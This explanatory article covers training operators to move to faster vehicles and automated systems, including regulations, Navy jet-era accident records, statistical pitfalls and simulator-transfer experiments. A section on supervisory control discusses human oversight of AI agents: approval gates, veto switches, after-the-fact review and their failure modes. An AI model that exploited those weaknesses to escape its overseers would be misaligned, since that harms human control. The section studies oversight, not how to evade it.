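# Training people to move to faster automated systems and to supervise them

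## What changes when a vehicle or system gets faster

Conversion training prepares a qualified operator for a different vehicle or system, as when an airline pilot changes from a propeller aircraft to a jet, a train driver moves to a high-speed line, or a ship's officer joins a fast ferry. In American aviation it is usually called transition training. The trainee already knows how to fly, drive or navigate, but does not know the new machine and may bring habits that are wrong for it. In psychology, transfer of training is the effect of earlier training or experience on performance in a new setting. The transfer is negative when old habits make performance worse.

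Higher speed leaves the operator less time to notice and correct a mistake. Designers often respond by automating part of the work, and the operator then spends much of their time monitoring the automation. The same change has happened outside vehicles, where some people now supervise trading software and others supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction.

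### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when nobody can correct it any more. Five steps have to fit inside it. The operator notices the sign, understands what it means, decides what to do and acts, and then the machine takes its own time to respond:

notice + understand + decide + act + machine response ≤ time budget

The steps can overlap (a driver may reach for the brake while still working out what is wrong), so adding their times slightly overestimates the total.

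A train approaching a curve with a limit of 80 km/h shows how higher speed leaves the driver less time to act. The example assumes that the train brakes at a constant 0.5 m/s², although real deceleration varies with the train, the gradient and the state of the rails. It also assumes that the driver's first cue, a sign or a familiar bridge, is 3 km before the curve. The distance needed to slow from speed v₁ to speed v₂ at deceleration a is (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a.

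| | From 200 km/h | From 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to slow to 80 km/h | about 2.6 km | about 0.6 km |
| Time spent braking | about 67 s | about 22 s |
| Track used up by a ten-second lapse | about 556 m | about 333 m |
| Time to spare after the cue, before braking must begin | about 7 s | about 71 s |

The faster train has 1.7 times the speed of the slower one but needs more than four times the distance to brake, because braking distance depends on the squares of the speeds. The ten-second lapse uses only 1.7 times as much track, but the spare time available to absorb it falls from over a minute to seven seconds. A driver who loses half a minute to a phone call can still brake comfortably from 120 km/h, but from 200 km/h will enter the curve at about 150 km/h. The 2013 derailment near Santiago de Compostela in Spain followed a missed slowdown of this kind.

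Training can shorten only some of the steps. A driver who knows the line notices and understands sooner, and a driver who has rehearsed the response decides sooner, but the braking still takes 67 seconds. A driver used to 120 km/h mainly has to relearn where to start braking, since the last safe braking point is about 2 km earlier. Equipment can also take over the human steps. Automatic train protection brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed, whether or not the driver has noticed.

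### Who requires conversion training

Aviation has the most detailed rules. EASA's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, part of the European Union's pilot licensing code, generally requires pilots to hold a class or type rating as well as a licence. A class rating covers a group of simpler aircraft, such as single-engine piston aeroplanes, while a type rating covers one model and its variants. For a type rating on a multi-pilot aircraft, the applicant must take an approved course, sit a written exam of at least 100 multiple-choice questions, and pass a skill test within six months of starting the course. The syllabus covers topics from runway widths to engine fires and, for aircraft with electronic displays, the logic and limits of the alerting systems and what to do when the computers fail.

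A pilot who already holds the type rating needs less training to fly a new variant. Differences training covers only how the new variant differs from the one the pilot knows, and EASA requires it to include practice on a training device or the aircraft. Familiarisation requires only additional knowledge, so a pilot can complete it without practice. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19200*, a horizontal line between two variants in EASA's published lists generally means that differences training is compulsory, so the pilot must practise the new behaviour rather than only read about it.

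The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, warns in *Transition Training*, a leaflet for private and other general-aviation pilots, that pilots are often unprepared for aircraft they may legally fly. It calls the first 50 to 100 hours in a new type "particularly dangerous", especially without a formal programme. Time in type is the number of hours an operator has spent on one particular model, so a captain with 12,000 hours in total may have 20 in type. The FAA gives the same advice to pilots moving to slower and simpler aircraft, so part of the danger of a faster machine comes from its unfamiliarity rather than its speed.

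Train drivers in the EU need two documents under *Directive 2007/59/EC* (2007). The licence attests medical fitness, basic education and general skills, and is valid across the EU for ten years. The employer issues the certificate, which is valid only for the lines and rolling stock named on it, and drivers are examined on each. The preferred way to learn a route is to ride it with another driver, by day and by night. Simulators are optional, though the directive recommends them for abnormal conditions. The directive has no separate category for high-speed driving, so it accounts for speed only through the requirements for each train and line. EIM, an association of European rail infrastructure managers, reported in *Revision of Directive 2007/59/EC on the certification of train drivers* (2026) that the European Commission intends to revise the directive, chiefly to simplify cross-border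 operation.

The High-Speed Craft Code, which covers fast ferries and similar vessels under the international convention on safety of life at sea, requires the master and every officer with an operational role to hold a type rating, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 20-14*. The U.S. rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *High-Speed Craft Type-Rating* section, limits each rating to one type and class of craft and to named routes. To add a route, an officer must make at least twelve round trips under a type-rated master, six of them in darkness. Without the night trips, the officer may sail that route only by day. The rating lapses after two years unless the officer shows recent service or retrains. Singapore also issues certificates specific to craft and route, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Type Rating Certificate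 for High-Speed Craft* page.

So regulators in three industries have arrived at much the same scheme, which suggests that experienced people think it sensible. This is weak evidence that the training prevents accidents, because the rules apply to everybody and leave no untrained group for comparison.

### From operating to supervising

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals and limits for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models this as a control loop in which the overseer monitors the system, weighs the risks against the goals of oversight, and decides whether to override, halt or do nothing. In this model, each intervention changes what there is to monitor next. Supervising is a different kind of job from the one the automation replaced. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman,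 Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argued that automation in general changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

How much a supervisor can do depends on their role in the action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clear way to sort these roles by what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

- **Approving each action** (human in the loop). Nothing happens without the person's consent. Baum and Laux call this a gate.
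- **Watching with the power to stop** (human on the loop). The system proceeds unless the person intervenes. They call this a switch.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** The action has already taken effect, and the reviewer can only change how the system behaves next time.

The older scale of automation levels puts a computer that acts if the human approves right next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that these two levels differ in kind, and the time each gives the person supports their argument. A system that needs approval waits while the person thinks, for as long as the task allows, whereas a person with a veto has to decide before the time runs out. Approval is therefore possible only where the system can safely pause, which a train at 200 km/h or an aircraft on approach cannot do.

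*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a weakness of each arrangement: approval is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, watching depends on vigilance that declines over time, and review of overall performance finds harm to individuals late. In people, the first problem is called approval fatigue, a decline in attention when someone is repeatedly asked to approve an automated system's actions. The name of an arrangement also guarantees little control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the question as "notification rather than control" if a system has already done something irreversible before it asks.

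Three more terms describe how supervisors fail. A supervisor who is **out of the loop** has lost track of what the automation is doing and is slow to take over. **Automation complacency** means checking a usually reliable automated system too little, as when a train driver stops looking at the speedometer because the speed control has never failed. **Automation bias** means following an automated recommendation despite available information that contradicts it, as when a driver reads "80" on a lineside board but keeps to the 200 on the cab display. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) grouped complacency and bias under misuse, their term for relying on automation too much.

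These failures can make each other worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) returns to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators lose skill and understanding of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, leaving them less ready when they are needed. It is a position paper that applies older research to AI agents, and much of its evidence on agents themselves is early.

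### Three cases of speed

"Faster" covers situations that call for quite different preparation.

When a machine gets faster but is still driven by hand, the operator performs every step, but sooner and with less room for delay. Operators need ordinary conversion training, which covers the new braking points and handling, the route, and the old habits that no longer fit. The 200 km/h train is an example of this if it has no automatic protection.

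**Automation that leaves seconds for a takeover.** A takeover is the passing of control from the automation back to the person. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may be watching a film when the system reaches its limits and asks them to take over. The time between that request and the end of automated control is called the time budget, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gives seven seconds as a widely cited value. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and doubt that any fixed value is suitable, since mean takeover times differ greatly between studies and a minority of drivers need far longer than the average. Takeovers improve as the budget grows past what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because a very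 early request can look like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose a budget equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer, an approach they consider promising but still in need of testing.

Drivers of cars that issue takeover requests mainly need practice at quickly working out what is happening around them. The request makes their job much easier, because the automation has already detected the problem. When automation fails without warning, the person must also notice the failure, and complacency makes them more likely to miss it.

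**Software that finishes before a person can react.** No amount of practice will let a person complete the five steps in time. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking in a car, which a person cannot correct as it happens but can adjust beforehand by changing its sensitivity or trigger distance. They call this anticipatory control and suggest that it may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale to correct in real time. Their argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. If it is right, the people in charge need to learn to set limits, choose which actions must wait for approval, read a record of what the system did and shut it down. An agent's task may also last an hour even though each action takes a moment, so a person can still step in during the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that this is most useful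 at decision boundaries and anomalies, rather than during the routine actions in between.

One machine can belong to more than one case. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency without asking. The driver needs a different kind of preparation for each, and training in quick reactions would help at most with overriding the route.

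### Errors, accidents and deaths

Whether preparation works depends on what one counts. An error rate is the number of mistakes per opportunity, for instance late braking per thousand approaches to a curve. An accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of exposure, such as flight hours or train-kilometres. A fatality rate is the number of deaths per unit of exposure. For accidents that begin with an operator's mistake, the three connect:

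deaths per trip = errors per trip × accidents per error × deaths per accident

Conversion training mainly affects the first factor, how often people make errors, though it can also teach them to catch an error in time. Automatic train protection affects the second, the chance that an error isn't caught in time, and may not change the number of errors. Higher speed raises the second factor because it leaves less time to catch an error. It also raises the third, the severity of a crash, because crash energy grows with the square of speed. A train at 200 km/h carries 2.8 times the energy of the same train at 120 km/h.

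The factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training halves the rate of late braking, but moving to a faster line makes each instance three times as likely to end in a derailment. The accident rate then rises by half, and someone comparing the records from before and after the move would wrongly conclude that the training had failed. A simulator study that measured only errors would show the benefit of the training but not the added danger.

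Accident counts without a measure of exposure are even weaker evidence. The FAA's leaflet reports 1,250 fatal loss-of-control accidents in general aviation between 2001 and 2010, with no figure for hours flown, and the count includes pilots who knew their aircraft well. It shows that loss of control kills many people, but not how much riskier a pilot's fiftieth hour in a new type of aircraft is than the five-hundredth.

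## What accident records show about pilots moving to faster aircraft

The US Navy began moving its pilots from propeller aircraft to jets in 1947, and the change caused heavy losses for decades. *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010) reports that the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew in 1954, with well over 50 accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The rate was much higher for fighters and attack aircraft flying from carriers. Rubel, a retired naval aviator, drew most of his figures from the Naval Safety Center's database.

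Before jets, pilots moved between aircraft with little formal instruction, because piston aircraft all worked in much the same way and landed at roughly the same speed. Robert Dunn, a retired vice admiral who once commanded the Naval Safety Center, described the custom in a talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library. The saying was "show me how to start it and I'll fly it", and a pilot would read the manual, show that he could find the controls blindfolded, and take off.

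Jets made this custom dangerous. They flew and landed faster, their early engines responded slowly to the throttle, and they burned fuel so quickly that a delay in landing could become an emergency. Rubel says that pilots with long experience at propeller speeds tended to adapt worse than pilots who started flying jets early in their careers. This would be negative transfer, which is plausible, but his evidence is weak. He saw senior pilots struggle most when the Navy replaced the piston-engined S-2 Tracker with the S-3 Viking jet, and he says several quit, had accidents or failed their flight checks, but he gives no counts. Senior pilots were also older, and many had probably spent more time in desk jobs, so old habits may not have been the main cause.

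His other example concerns the A-3 Skywarrior, a large carrier jet. The Navy brought in senior pilots from land-based patrol aircraft, who had a series of accidents, and the commander of the Sixth Fleet asked for only carrier-trained pilots. The patrol pilots were used to flying slower aircraft, but they also lacked experience landing on ships.

### How bad the jet years were

The 1954 figures came after a large fall in the Navy's accident rate. Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* gives 83.3 major non-combat mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in 1945, when the Navy flew propeller aircraft, and 51.2 in 1953, a fall of almost 40% while jets were arriving. Wartime is a poor baseline because the Navy was training huge numbers of new pilots in a hurry, but Rubel also writes that accident rates before the Second World War were hardly better than those of the early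 jet years. Some of the worst losses of the early 1950s did not involve jets. Dunn mentions an anti-submarine squadron that lost all 22 of its aircraft in one six-month cruise, and a propeller-driven transport that flew into trees in 1953, killing 40 of the 42 trainee officers on board.

Deaths per lost aircraft rose from about 0.5 in 1945 to about 0.7 in 1954. This may be because faster crashes are harder to survive, but a shift toward aircraft with larger crews could also explain it.

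Rubel's most striking statistic, that 88% of all F-8 Crusaders were destroyed, needs correcting because it treats every mishap as the loss of an aircraft. The Crusader was a supersonic fighter with a reputation for being hard to master. Vought built 1,261 of them, and 1,106 had mishaps before the Navy retired the type. In 1945 the Navy recorded 13,201 major mishaps and 6,497 destroyed aircraft, or about one aircraft destroyed for every two mishaps. If the ratio was the same for the F-8, which there is no particular reason to assume, about 550 were destroyed, or 44% of production. That would still be a dreadful record.

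In his account, pilots caused most of the mishaps, though aircraft design or bad planning often contributed. In 1950, off Korea, a carrier staff tried to swap 64 Panther jets between two ships. Bad weather had closed the airfields ashore, heavy seas were pitching the flight decks, and the staff had not allowed for how briefly a jet can stay in the air. The pilots ran short of fuel and broke up a number of aircraft trying to land. Conversion training for those pilots would have done little good, because the planners on the ship were the ones who needed to relearn how much time a jet allows.

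### The replacement training squadrons

The Navy's main response was to stop converting pilots to new aircraft inside their operational squadrons. After the war, it had disbanded much of each carrier's air group at the end of a cruise. The next group sometimes kept only one or two trained pilots and began its real training after the ship had sailed. In 1956 the fleet received six new high-performance jet types, and Captain Robert Dose, who ran the new training on the Atlantic coast, said accidents in them had reached alarming proportions. *RAG CVG-4 Formed*, a *Naval Aviation News* report reprinted by a veterans' website, describes the programme's first year.

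Pilots spent about four and a half months in a replacement air group, a shore-based unit whose squadrons each taught one or a few types of aircraft. They first took an instrument-flying course, then went through ground school and simulator sessions, where instructors rehearsed every emergency they could think of and reproduced the aircraft's odd noises. They then taxied the real aircraft around the airfield without taking off. On the first solo flight, an instructor followed in a second aircraft and talked the pilot through climbs, approaches and landings. Each type had a 50-hour syllabus, with one instructor to four students, and an officer with 4,000 hours had to complete the same syllabus as a new ensign.

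Dunn traces this standardisation to the discovery that east coast pilots were landing the A-4 Skyhawk on carriers with its speed brakes in, while west coast pilots had them out. An admiral asked why, and nobody had a good answer. A programme called NATOPS then introduced detailed standard manuals, against some resistance. Many aviators feared that fixed procedures would make pilots worse at improvising in an emergency. Rubel thinks the deeper problem was professional pride, because the old seat-of-the-pants skills were what had made someone a good pilot.

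Captain James Flatley, a wartime fighter pilot who took over the Navy's small safety office, had already sent the chief of naval operations a 64-page critique in 1953. The Navy also began formally training safety officers at the University of Southern California. Until then, squadrons had usually given the job to a junior officer with other duties.

By November 1958, Dose's pilots had flown 4,396.9 training hours in the Crusader without losing an aircraft through a trainee's fault. At the Navy's overall 1953 rate, one would expect about two accidents in that many hours, with roughly a one in ten chance of none. The result is more impressive because a fighter as difficult as the Crusader should have had more accidents than the average aircraft. But Dose counted only destroyed aircraft, and only those for which a trainee was to blame. Two of his other squadrons had three accidents between them.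 His figures are encouraging, but they come from less than a year of the programme, and as its head he chose which results to give the Navy magazine that printed them.

### What else changed in the same years

The Navy's wider record is more impressive. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) reports that the Navy cut its major-mishap rate by more than half between 1958 and 1963, while it was flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history. The replacement squadrons got going in the same years and may have contributed to the drop, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it.

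But the Navy was changing much else at the same time. It adopted the angled flight deck, a British development that lets a pilot who misses the arresting wires fly off and try again instead of running into a barrier or parked aircraft. An optical landing system replaced the officer who guided pilots in with hand-held paddles. Pilots also got steam catapults, better radios, refuelling in flight and a cockpit instrument that made it easier to judge approach speed. The personnel bureau took over the choice of squadron commanders, who had often got their posts through friends in the Pentagon. A comprehensive maintenance programme began in 1959. The replacement squadrons also did more than train pilots. They concentrated each type of aircraft at one air station, with its spare parts and best mechanics, and trained the mechanics too.

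Some people credit the angled deck with nearly all of the improvement. A passage quoted in *Prof Rubel on lean manning* (CDR Salamander, 2009) says that angled decks alone halved the accident rate, but doesn't show how this was worked out. Dunn reasonably objects to such explanations because about 80% of naval flying did not take place from carriers. But hours are the wrong measure here, since carrier flying was much more dangerous. If carrier flights made up 20% of the hours and had four times the accident rate of other flights (an invented figure), they would have accounted for half of all accidents, and a better deck could have greatly reduced the total.

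Another possible cause is that the Navy introduced fewer new aircraft. Rubel counts 22 Navy fighters that first flew between 1945 and 1959, and only five in the following 46 years. Even experienced pilots start each new type with zero hours in it, so fewer types mean fewer conversions. If this was a cause, it would support the idea that conversion is dangerous, but it wouldn't show that training makes it safer.

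The US Air Force provides a rough check, since it was also moving to jets but had no carriers. *A Plague of Accidents* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) gives the Air Force's rate of Class A mishaps, which are those that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cause more than $1 million in damage.

| | Major mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| Navy, 1945 | 83.3 |
| Air Force, 1947 | 44.2 |
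| Navy, 1953 | 51.2 |
| Air Force, 1959 | below 10 |
| Navy, 1999–2003 | 1.9 |
| Air Force, 2002 | 1.5 |

From 1947 to 1959 the Air Force's accident rate halved about every five and a half years. The Navy's celebrated fall by more than half in six years is close to the Air Force's average pace over those twelve years, which the Air Force achieved without angled decks or replacement air groups. Better engines and instruments probably helped both services. The comparison doesn't prove that training was unimportant, because the Air Force had also tightened discipline. It had set up a flight safety directorate of 525 people when the Navy's equivalent had 25, and it punished crews it found at fault.

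The Navy's problem continued after 1963. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* quotes an admiral who put losses at "upward of 100" aircraft a year, two decades after the replacement squadrons opened. Rubel dates parity with the Air Force to 1988, when the F/A-18 Hornet had reached the fleet in numbers, and he argues that the technical difficulties of carrier jets persisted until the Hornet arrived. If he is right, good training made difficult aircraft safer, but the Navy still needed aircraft easier to fly.

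Dunn ranks the replacement squadrons as the second most important cause of the improvement, after the creation of the safety centre he later commanded. He may well be right about the training. It addressed the situation that was killing people, and experienced officers who had flown under both systems thought it far better. Splitting the accidents by the pilot's hours in type would help test this, because training should have reduced mishaps among newcomers faster than it reduced engine failures among veterans, but Rubel's totals can't be split that way. Dunn told an audience at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library that simulators clearly improve safety but that nobody has been able to determine by how much.

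### The first hundred hours in a light aircraft

Private pilots have no equivalent of a replacement air group. In American general aviation, only the larger turbine types require formal transition training, and owners of fast single-engine aeroplanes mostly have to arrange their own. This is the background to the FAA's warning about the first 50 to 100 hours in a new type.

The claim is often repeated, but data supporting it are hard to find. The FAA's leaflet gives none, and AIN, an aviation news service, repeated the warning without adding any. According to AVweb's *AOPA Releases Aircraft Transition Course*, the safety institute of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) gives a different number, the first ten hours. Both could be true if the risk starts very high and declines slowly, but then someone should be able to show that decline with data.

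Safety bodies mostly publish individual cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2015), which investigates transport accidents, describes a pilot who had 2,130 hours in single-engine aeroplanes but only 10 in the model he lost control of. It also describes a commercial pilot who lost control of a seaplane while landing on water. She had 232 hours in that aeroplane, well past the supposed danger zone, but had made only one 180-degree turn at high speed on the water during her initial training. Hours in a particular model are only an indirect measure of how much a pilot has practised handling the situation that leads to an accident.

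AOPA's *Managing transitions* looks at accidents during instruction in which the student already held a rating for that category of aircraft. Training on a model new to the pilot accounted for nearly 20% of them, more than any other kind of advanced training. This could mean that unfamiliar models are dangerous, or that pilots do a lot of this training. The count also leaves out pilots who learned the aircraft from its previous owner or a friend, since investigators usually class those flights as personal.

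All of this leaves out exposure, the number of hours flown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilots of some model fly 100,000 hours in total and have 40 accidents, and that a tenth of the flying and a quarter of the accidents fall within a pilot's first 100 hours in the model.

| | Hours flown | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 hours in type | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
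| Later hours | 90,000 | 30 | 33 |

An hour flown by a newcomer is three times as risky as an hour flown later. But if newcomers did a quarter of the flying, the same ten accidents would give them the same hourly risk as everyone else. That share is plausible for private flying, since a pilot who flies 40 hours a year takes two and a half years to complete the first hundred hours.

American investigators often record how many hours an accident pilot had flown in that type of aircraft, so accidents can be grouped by experience. There is no equivalent record for pilots who didn't crash, so the total hours flown at each level of experience are unknown. The data are no better for helicopters. *Data-driven analysis and new findings on the loss of tail rotor effectiveness* explains that the FAA relies on a small voluntary survey, which gives one estimate of flight hours for a whole category of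 quite different machines.

Even in a perfect table, an accident rate that falls as pilots gain hours in a model would not prove that they are learning. Suppose half the pilots are careful, with 30 accidents per 100,000 hours, half are careless, with 90, and nobody improves. If most of the careless pilots crash, quit out of fear or sell the aircraft within their first 100 hours, careful pilots fly most of the later hours, and the rate falls from 60 towards 30, as it might if pilots were learning. Separating the two explanations would require following the same pilots over time.

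None of this makes the FAA's advice bad. Pilots do crash because they don't know an aircraft, and an hour with a competent instructor costs little. But the records don't support any particular threshold, or a figure for how much risk the instruction removes. They also contain little about speed itself. According to an FAA circular quoted by the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2015), moving down in performance without proper training is as risky as moving up.

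### When training became compulsory for one model

The FAA has sometimes required special training for a particular aircraft with a bad accident record. In 1995 it did so for the Robinson R22 and R44, two light helicopters. Many people learn to fly in the R22, whose main rotor is so light that it loses speed within a second or two if the engine fails and the pilot doesn't react. The training covers low rotor speed and the abrupt manoeuvres that can make the rotor blades strike the helicopter's body. In 2008 the FAA did something similar for the Mitsubishi MU-2, a fast twin turboprop that rolls using spoilers on the wings instead of ailerons. Pilots still need no type rating for the MU-2, but they must take training specific to it, with regular refreshers.

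Both rules look like natural experiments on conversion training, since the same aircraft model flew before and after. The FAA reports that the kind of accident it was trying to prevent became rarer, but the effect of the training can't be inferred from that change.

One reason is regression to the mean. Suppose 20 aircraft models each average four accidents a year, and that average never changes. By chance, about one of the 20 will have eight or more accidents in any given year. If a regulator notices that model and orders special training, it will have about four accidents the next year, and the training will seem to have halved the accidents even though it had no effect. Real regulators look at more than one year and examine causes as well as counts, so the bias is smaller in practice. But no agency imposes a special rule on a model that has just had unusually few accidents, so the bias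 always makes the rule look more effective than it is.

A compulsory course also changes who flies the aircraft. It takes time and money, so owners who fly rarely or resent training may sell. The number of accidents then falls because there is less flying, and the accident rate can fall because the remaining pilots are keener. The lower rate is a real gain in safety, but it comes from some owners leaving, not from what the course teaches. Publicity about the danger, changes to the aircraft and new operating limits also tend to reduce accidents, often in the same year.

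A fair test would compare accidents per flight hour for the model with those for similar models that had no new rule, over several years before and after the rule. This is difficult for the Robinsons because reliable flight hours are lacking for individual helicopter models. *Statistical learning for turboshaft helicopter accidents using logistic regression* notes that the records also lack the type of mission, which can be badly misleading. Heavy six-bladed helicopters had one of the highest accident probabilities in that analysis, but they spend their time hauling loads slung underneath.

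### Comparing groups of pilots

The alternative is to compare different groups of pilots or aircraft over the same period, which removes trends over time but introduces differences between the groups. The NTSB faced this problem in a 2010 study that compared light aircraft with electronic cockpits, where screens replace the traditional round dials, to aircraft of the same age with conventional instruments. The two groups had similar overall accident rates, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high for aircraft with electronic cockpits, at about 1.0 per 100,000 flight hours against 0.4.

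Pilots might have been struggling with an unfamiliar system, and the NTSB called for training specific to the equipment. However, owners used the two groups of aircraft differently. Those with electronic cockpits made longer trips and flew more often on instruments, in weather where accidents tend to be fatal. Many of the conventional aircraft were used for training, where minor, non-fatal landing accidents are common. The study therefore gives good evidence that the new displays did not bring the hoped-for safety gain, but much weaker evidence that poor conversion was the reason.

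The comparison most favorable to training comes from FlightSafety International, a company that sells it. According to AVweb's *Are Simulator-Trained Pilots Really Safer?*, the company looked in 1986 at fatal accidents in Cessna and Piper piston twins during 1983 and 1984 and found 53 among 12,810 aircraft. It had trained 1,521 pilots on those types in the same two years and calculated that about six of them should have had a fatal accident. None did, and the probability of that happening by chance was under 1%.

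The expected figure of six seems to assume one pilot per aircraft, since spreading 53 accidents evenly over 12,810 aircraft and multiplying by the 1,521 trained pilots gives 6.3. If each aircraft had two regular pilots, the expected number would drop to about three. Pilots killed before they could take the course could not have joined the trained group, so the comparison should count only the time after each pilot's course. That would halve the expected number again, to about 1.6, if the courses were spread evenly over the two years. With 1.6 fatal accidents expected, the group would have none about one time in five by chance.

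People who pay for a simulator course, or whose employers pay, are also likely to be more careful than average and to have better-maintained aircraft, so they would probably have had fewer accidents than average even without the course. FlightSafety's training may still have helped, and the effect could be large, but its figures can't establish this because they aren't adjusted for who signed up. The same data cast some doubt on the 100-hour rule. The pilots in the fatal accidents averaged 420 hours in type, although a few veterans can raise an average considerably. To conclude, as AVweb does, that experienced pilots are no safer, we would need to know how many hours the survivors had.

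Knecht and Smith (2013), in *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type*, did a more careful study for the FAA. They compared private pilots who had qualified at a school with an FAA-approved programme to pilots who had learned from instructors working under looser rules. The two groups later had similar records of serious accidents. Whether the pilot's examiner came from the school or from outside also made no apparent difference. Pilots tested by the FAA's own inspectors did better, but there were only 22 of them in the accident data.

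This result doesn't show that training is unimportant, because every pilot in the study had been trained and had passed the same kind of test. The study compared two routes to one standard, and it concerned a pilot's first licence, not a move to a faster aircraft. The data were also incomplete. Knecht and Smith could use only 1,868 of the 7,342 people in the accident files, mainly because the FAA's records of schools and examiners began only in 1995 and because pilots' certificate numbers didn't match between the two agencies' databases. Only 175 of those 1,868 came from the approved schools.

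Knecht and Smith counted accidents over a fixed period of several years because flight hours were not available. About 68% of the accident pilots from approved schools held an instrument rating, against 42% of the others, which suggests that the two groups went on to do different kinds of flying. If the approved-school pilots also flew more hours, an equal number of accidents would mean a lower risk per hour, and the accident counts would not have shown a real benefit of the structured course. Knecht and Smith recommended that the FAA and the NTSB use a single shared identification number for each pilot.

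## Experiments on carrying skills from one vehicle to another

The main weakness of accident records is that people who take a course differ from people who don't. An experiment can avoid this because the researcher decides who gets the training, preferably at random. One group trains first in a simulator or an earlier vehicle, a control group goes straight to the target vehicle, and the researcher compares how the two groups perform in it.

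### Measuring transfer

A common method is to count the hours each group needs in the real aircraft to reach a fixed standard. Suppose the control group needs 10 hours, and the other group needs only 7 after spending 6 hours in a simulator. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

(control group's hours − trained group's hours) / simulator hours = (10 − 7) / 6 = 0.5

Each simulator hour replaced half an hour of flying, so the simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than half as much as an hour in the aircraft. Pilots trained in the simulator took longer to learn, 13 hours compared with 10 for the control group. The simulator may be worth using even if it costs more than that, since a beginner's mistakes in it hurt nobody.

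The ratio usually falls as pilots spend longer in the simulator. In this example, the figures in the last row are also invented:

| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours needed | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the latest six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – |
| 6 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

If the trained group needed more hours than the control group, the ratio would be negative, and so would the transfer.

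The ratio is a poor guide to safety. Both groups fly until they reach the same standard, so they finish about equally good at whatever the test covers, and the ratio measures only how quickly they got there. It also averages over the whole course. A simulator could save three hours of flying while teaching pilots the wrong response to one rare emergency, and the ratio would still be 0.5 if the test left that emergency out.

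Many experimenters never test their pilots in an aircraft. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, distinguish true transfer studies, which end with a test in the real aircraft, from quasi-transfer studies, which use a simulator instead. Quasi-transfer studies are cheaper and allow researchers to test how pilots handle engine fires and other emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in flight.

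Tests in a simulator are weaker evidence than tests in a real vehicle because the simulator's faults are present in both the training and the test. If a simulator responds too gently to the rudder, pilots who train in it learn to push the pedals hard. They score well when tested in the same simulator, but the habit could be dangerous in the air. The test also lacks the fear and surprise of a real emergency. One group may also know the test device better from practising on it. In a 2005 experiment that Neal and colleagues describe, 63 pilots practised on either a personal-computer trainer or a more elaborate training device, and then all took the test on the elaborate one.

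### What the reviews found

The best-known review is a 1992 meta-analysis by Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas, which combined military experiments published between 1957 and 1986. In 247 articles and reports, they found only 26 experiments with enough information to use, 19 on jets and seven on helicopters. According to *Simulation-Based Training*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, more than 90% of the comparisons in the jet studies favoured training in both a simulator and an aircraft over training in the aircraft alone.

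This is good evidence that simulators help jet pilots learn, but it only counts how often the simulator group did better, not by how much. One experiment can also supply several comparisons, so they aren't independent. If any of the simulator groups flew as many hours as their control groups, they had more practice overall, which may explain their advantage.

There was less evidence on helicopters. Cross remarked in *Training Effectiveness Assessment* that people who looked into the research on helicopter simulators were shocked by how little there was, given the enormous sums the military had spent on the simulators.

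Neal and colleagues looked for newer work and narrowed about 3,980 papers to 26 experiments on aeroplane pilots, published between 2004 and 2018. Only ten of these tested pilots in a real aircraft. They found no meta-analysis or systematic review of transfer in aviation published after 2013, so there is no up-to-date estimate of how large the effect of transfer is. They think researchers still study whatever their equipment makes easy rather than the main problems of pilot training, a complaint made in 1966.

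One of the ten true transfer studies shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Taylor and colleagues checked the instrument flying of 75 pilots in either a personal-computer trainer, a more elaborate training device or an aeroplane, then checked all of them again in the aeroplane. They found no significant differences between the groups. But with 25 pilots in each group, a study would miss a difference between pass rates of 50% and 70% about two times in three. Pilots' results on the first check also did not predict their results on the second, which suggests the check may not measure skill reliably.

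Researchers have studied simulator motion more thoroughly. Airline simulators stand on moving legs that tilt and shake the cabin. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* reports three studies for the FAA in which some pilots trained with the motion on and others with it off, and all then took a test in the same simulator with motion. The differences between the groups were too small to matter in operation, for a small turboprop as well as a four-engine jumbo jet, and for new as well as experienced pilots of the aircraft. These were all quasi-transfer tests, done in a simulator rather than an aircraft. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a 2005 meta-analysis that found a slight but statistically insignificant advantage for motion. It pooled only seven studies, four of which tested pilots in an aircraft.

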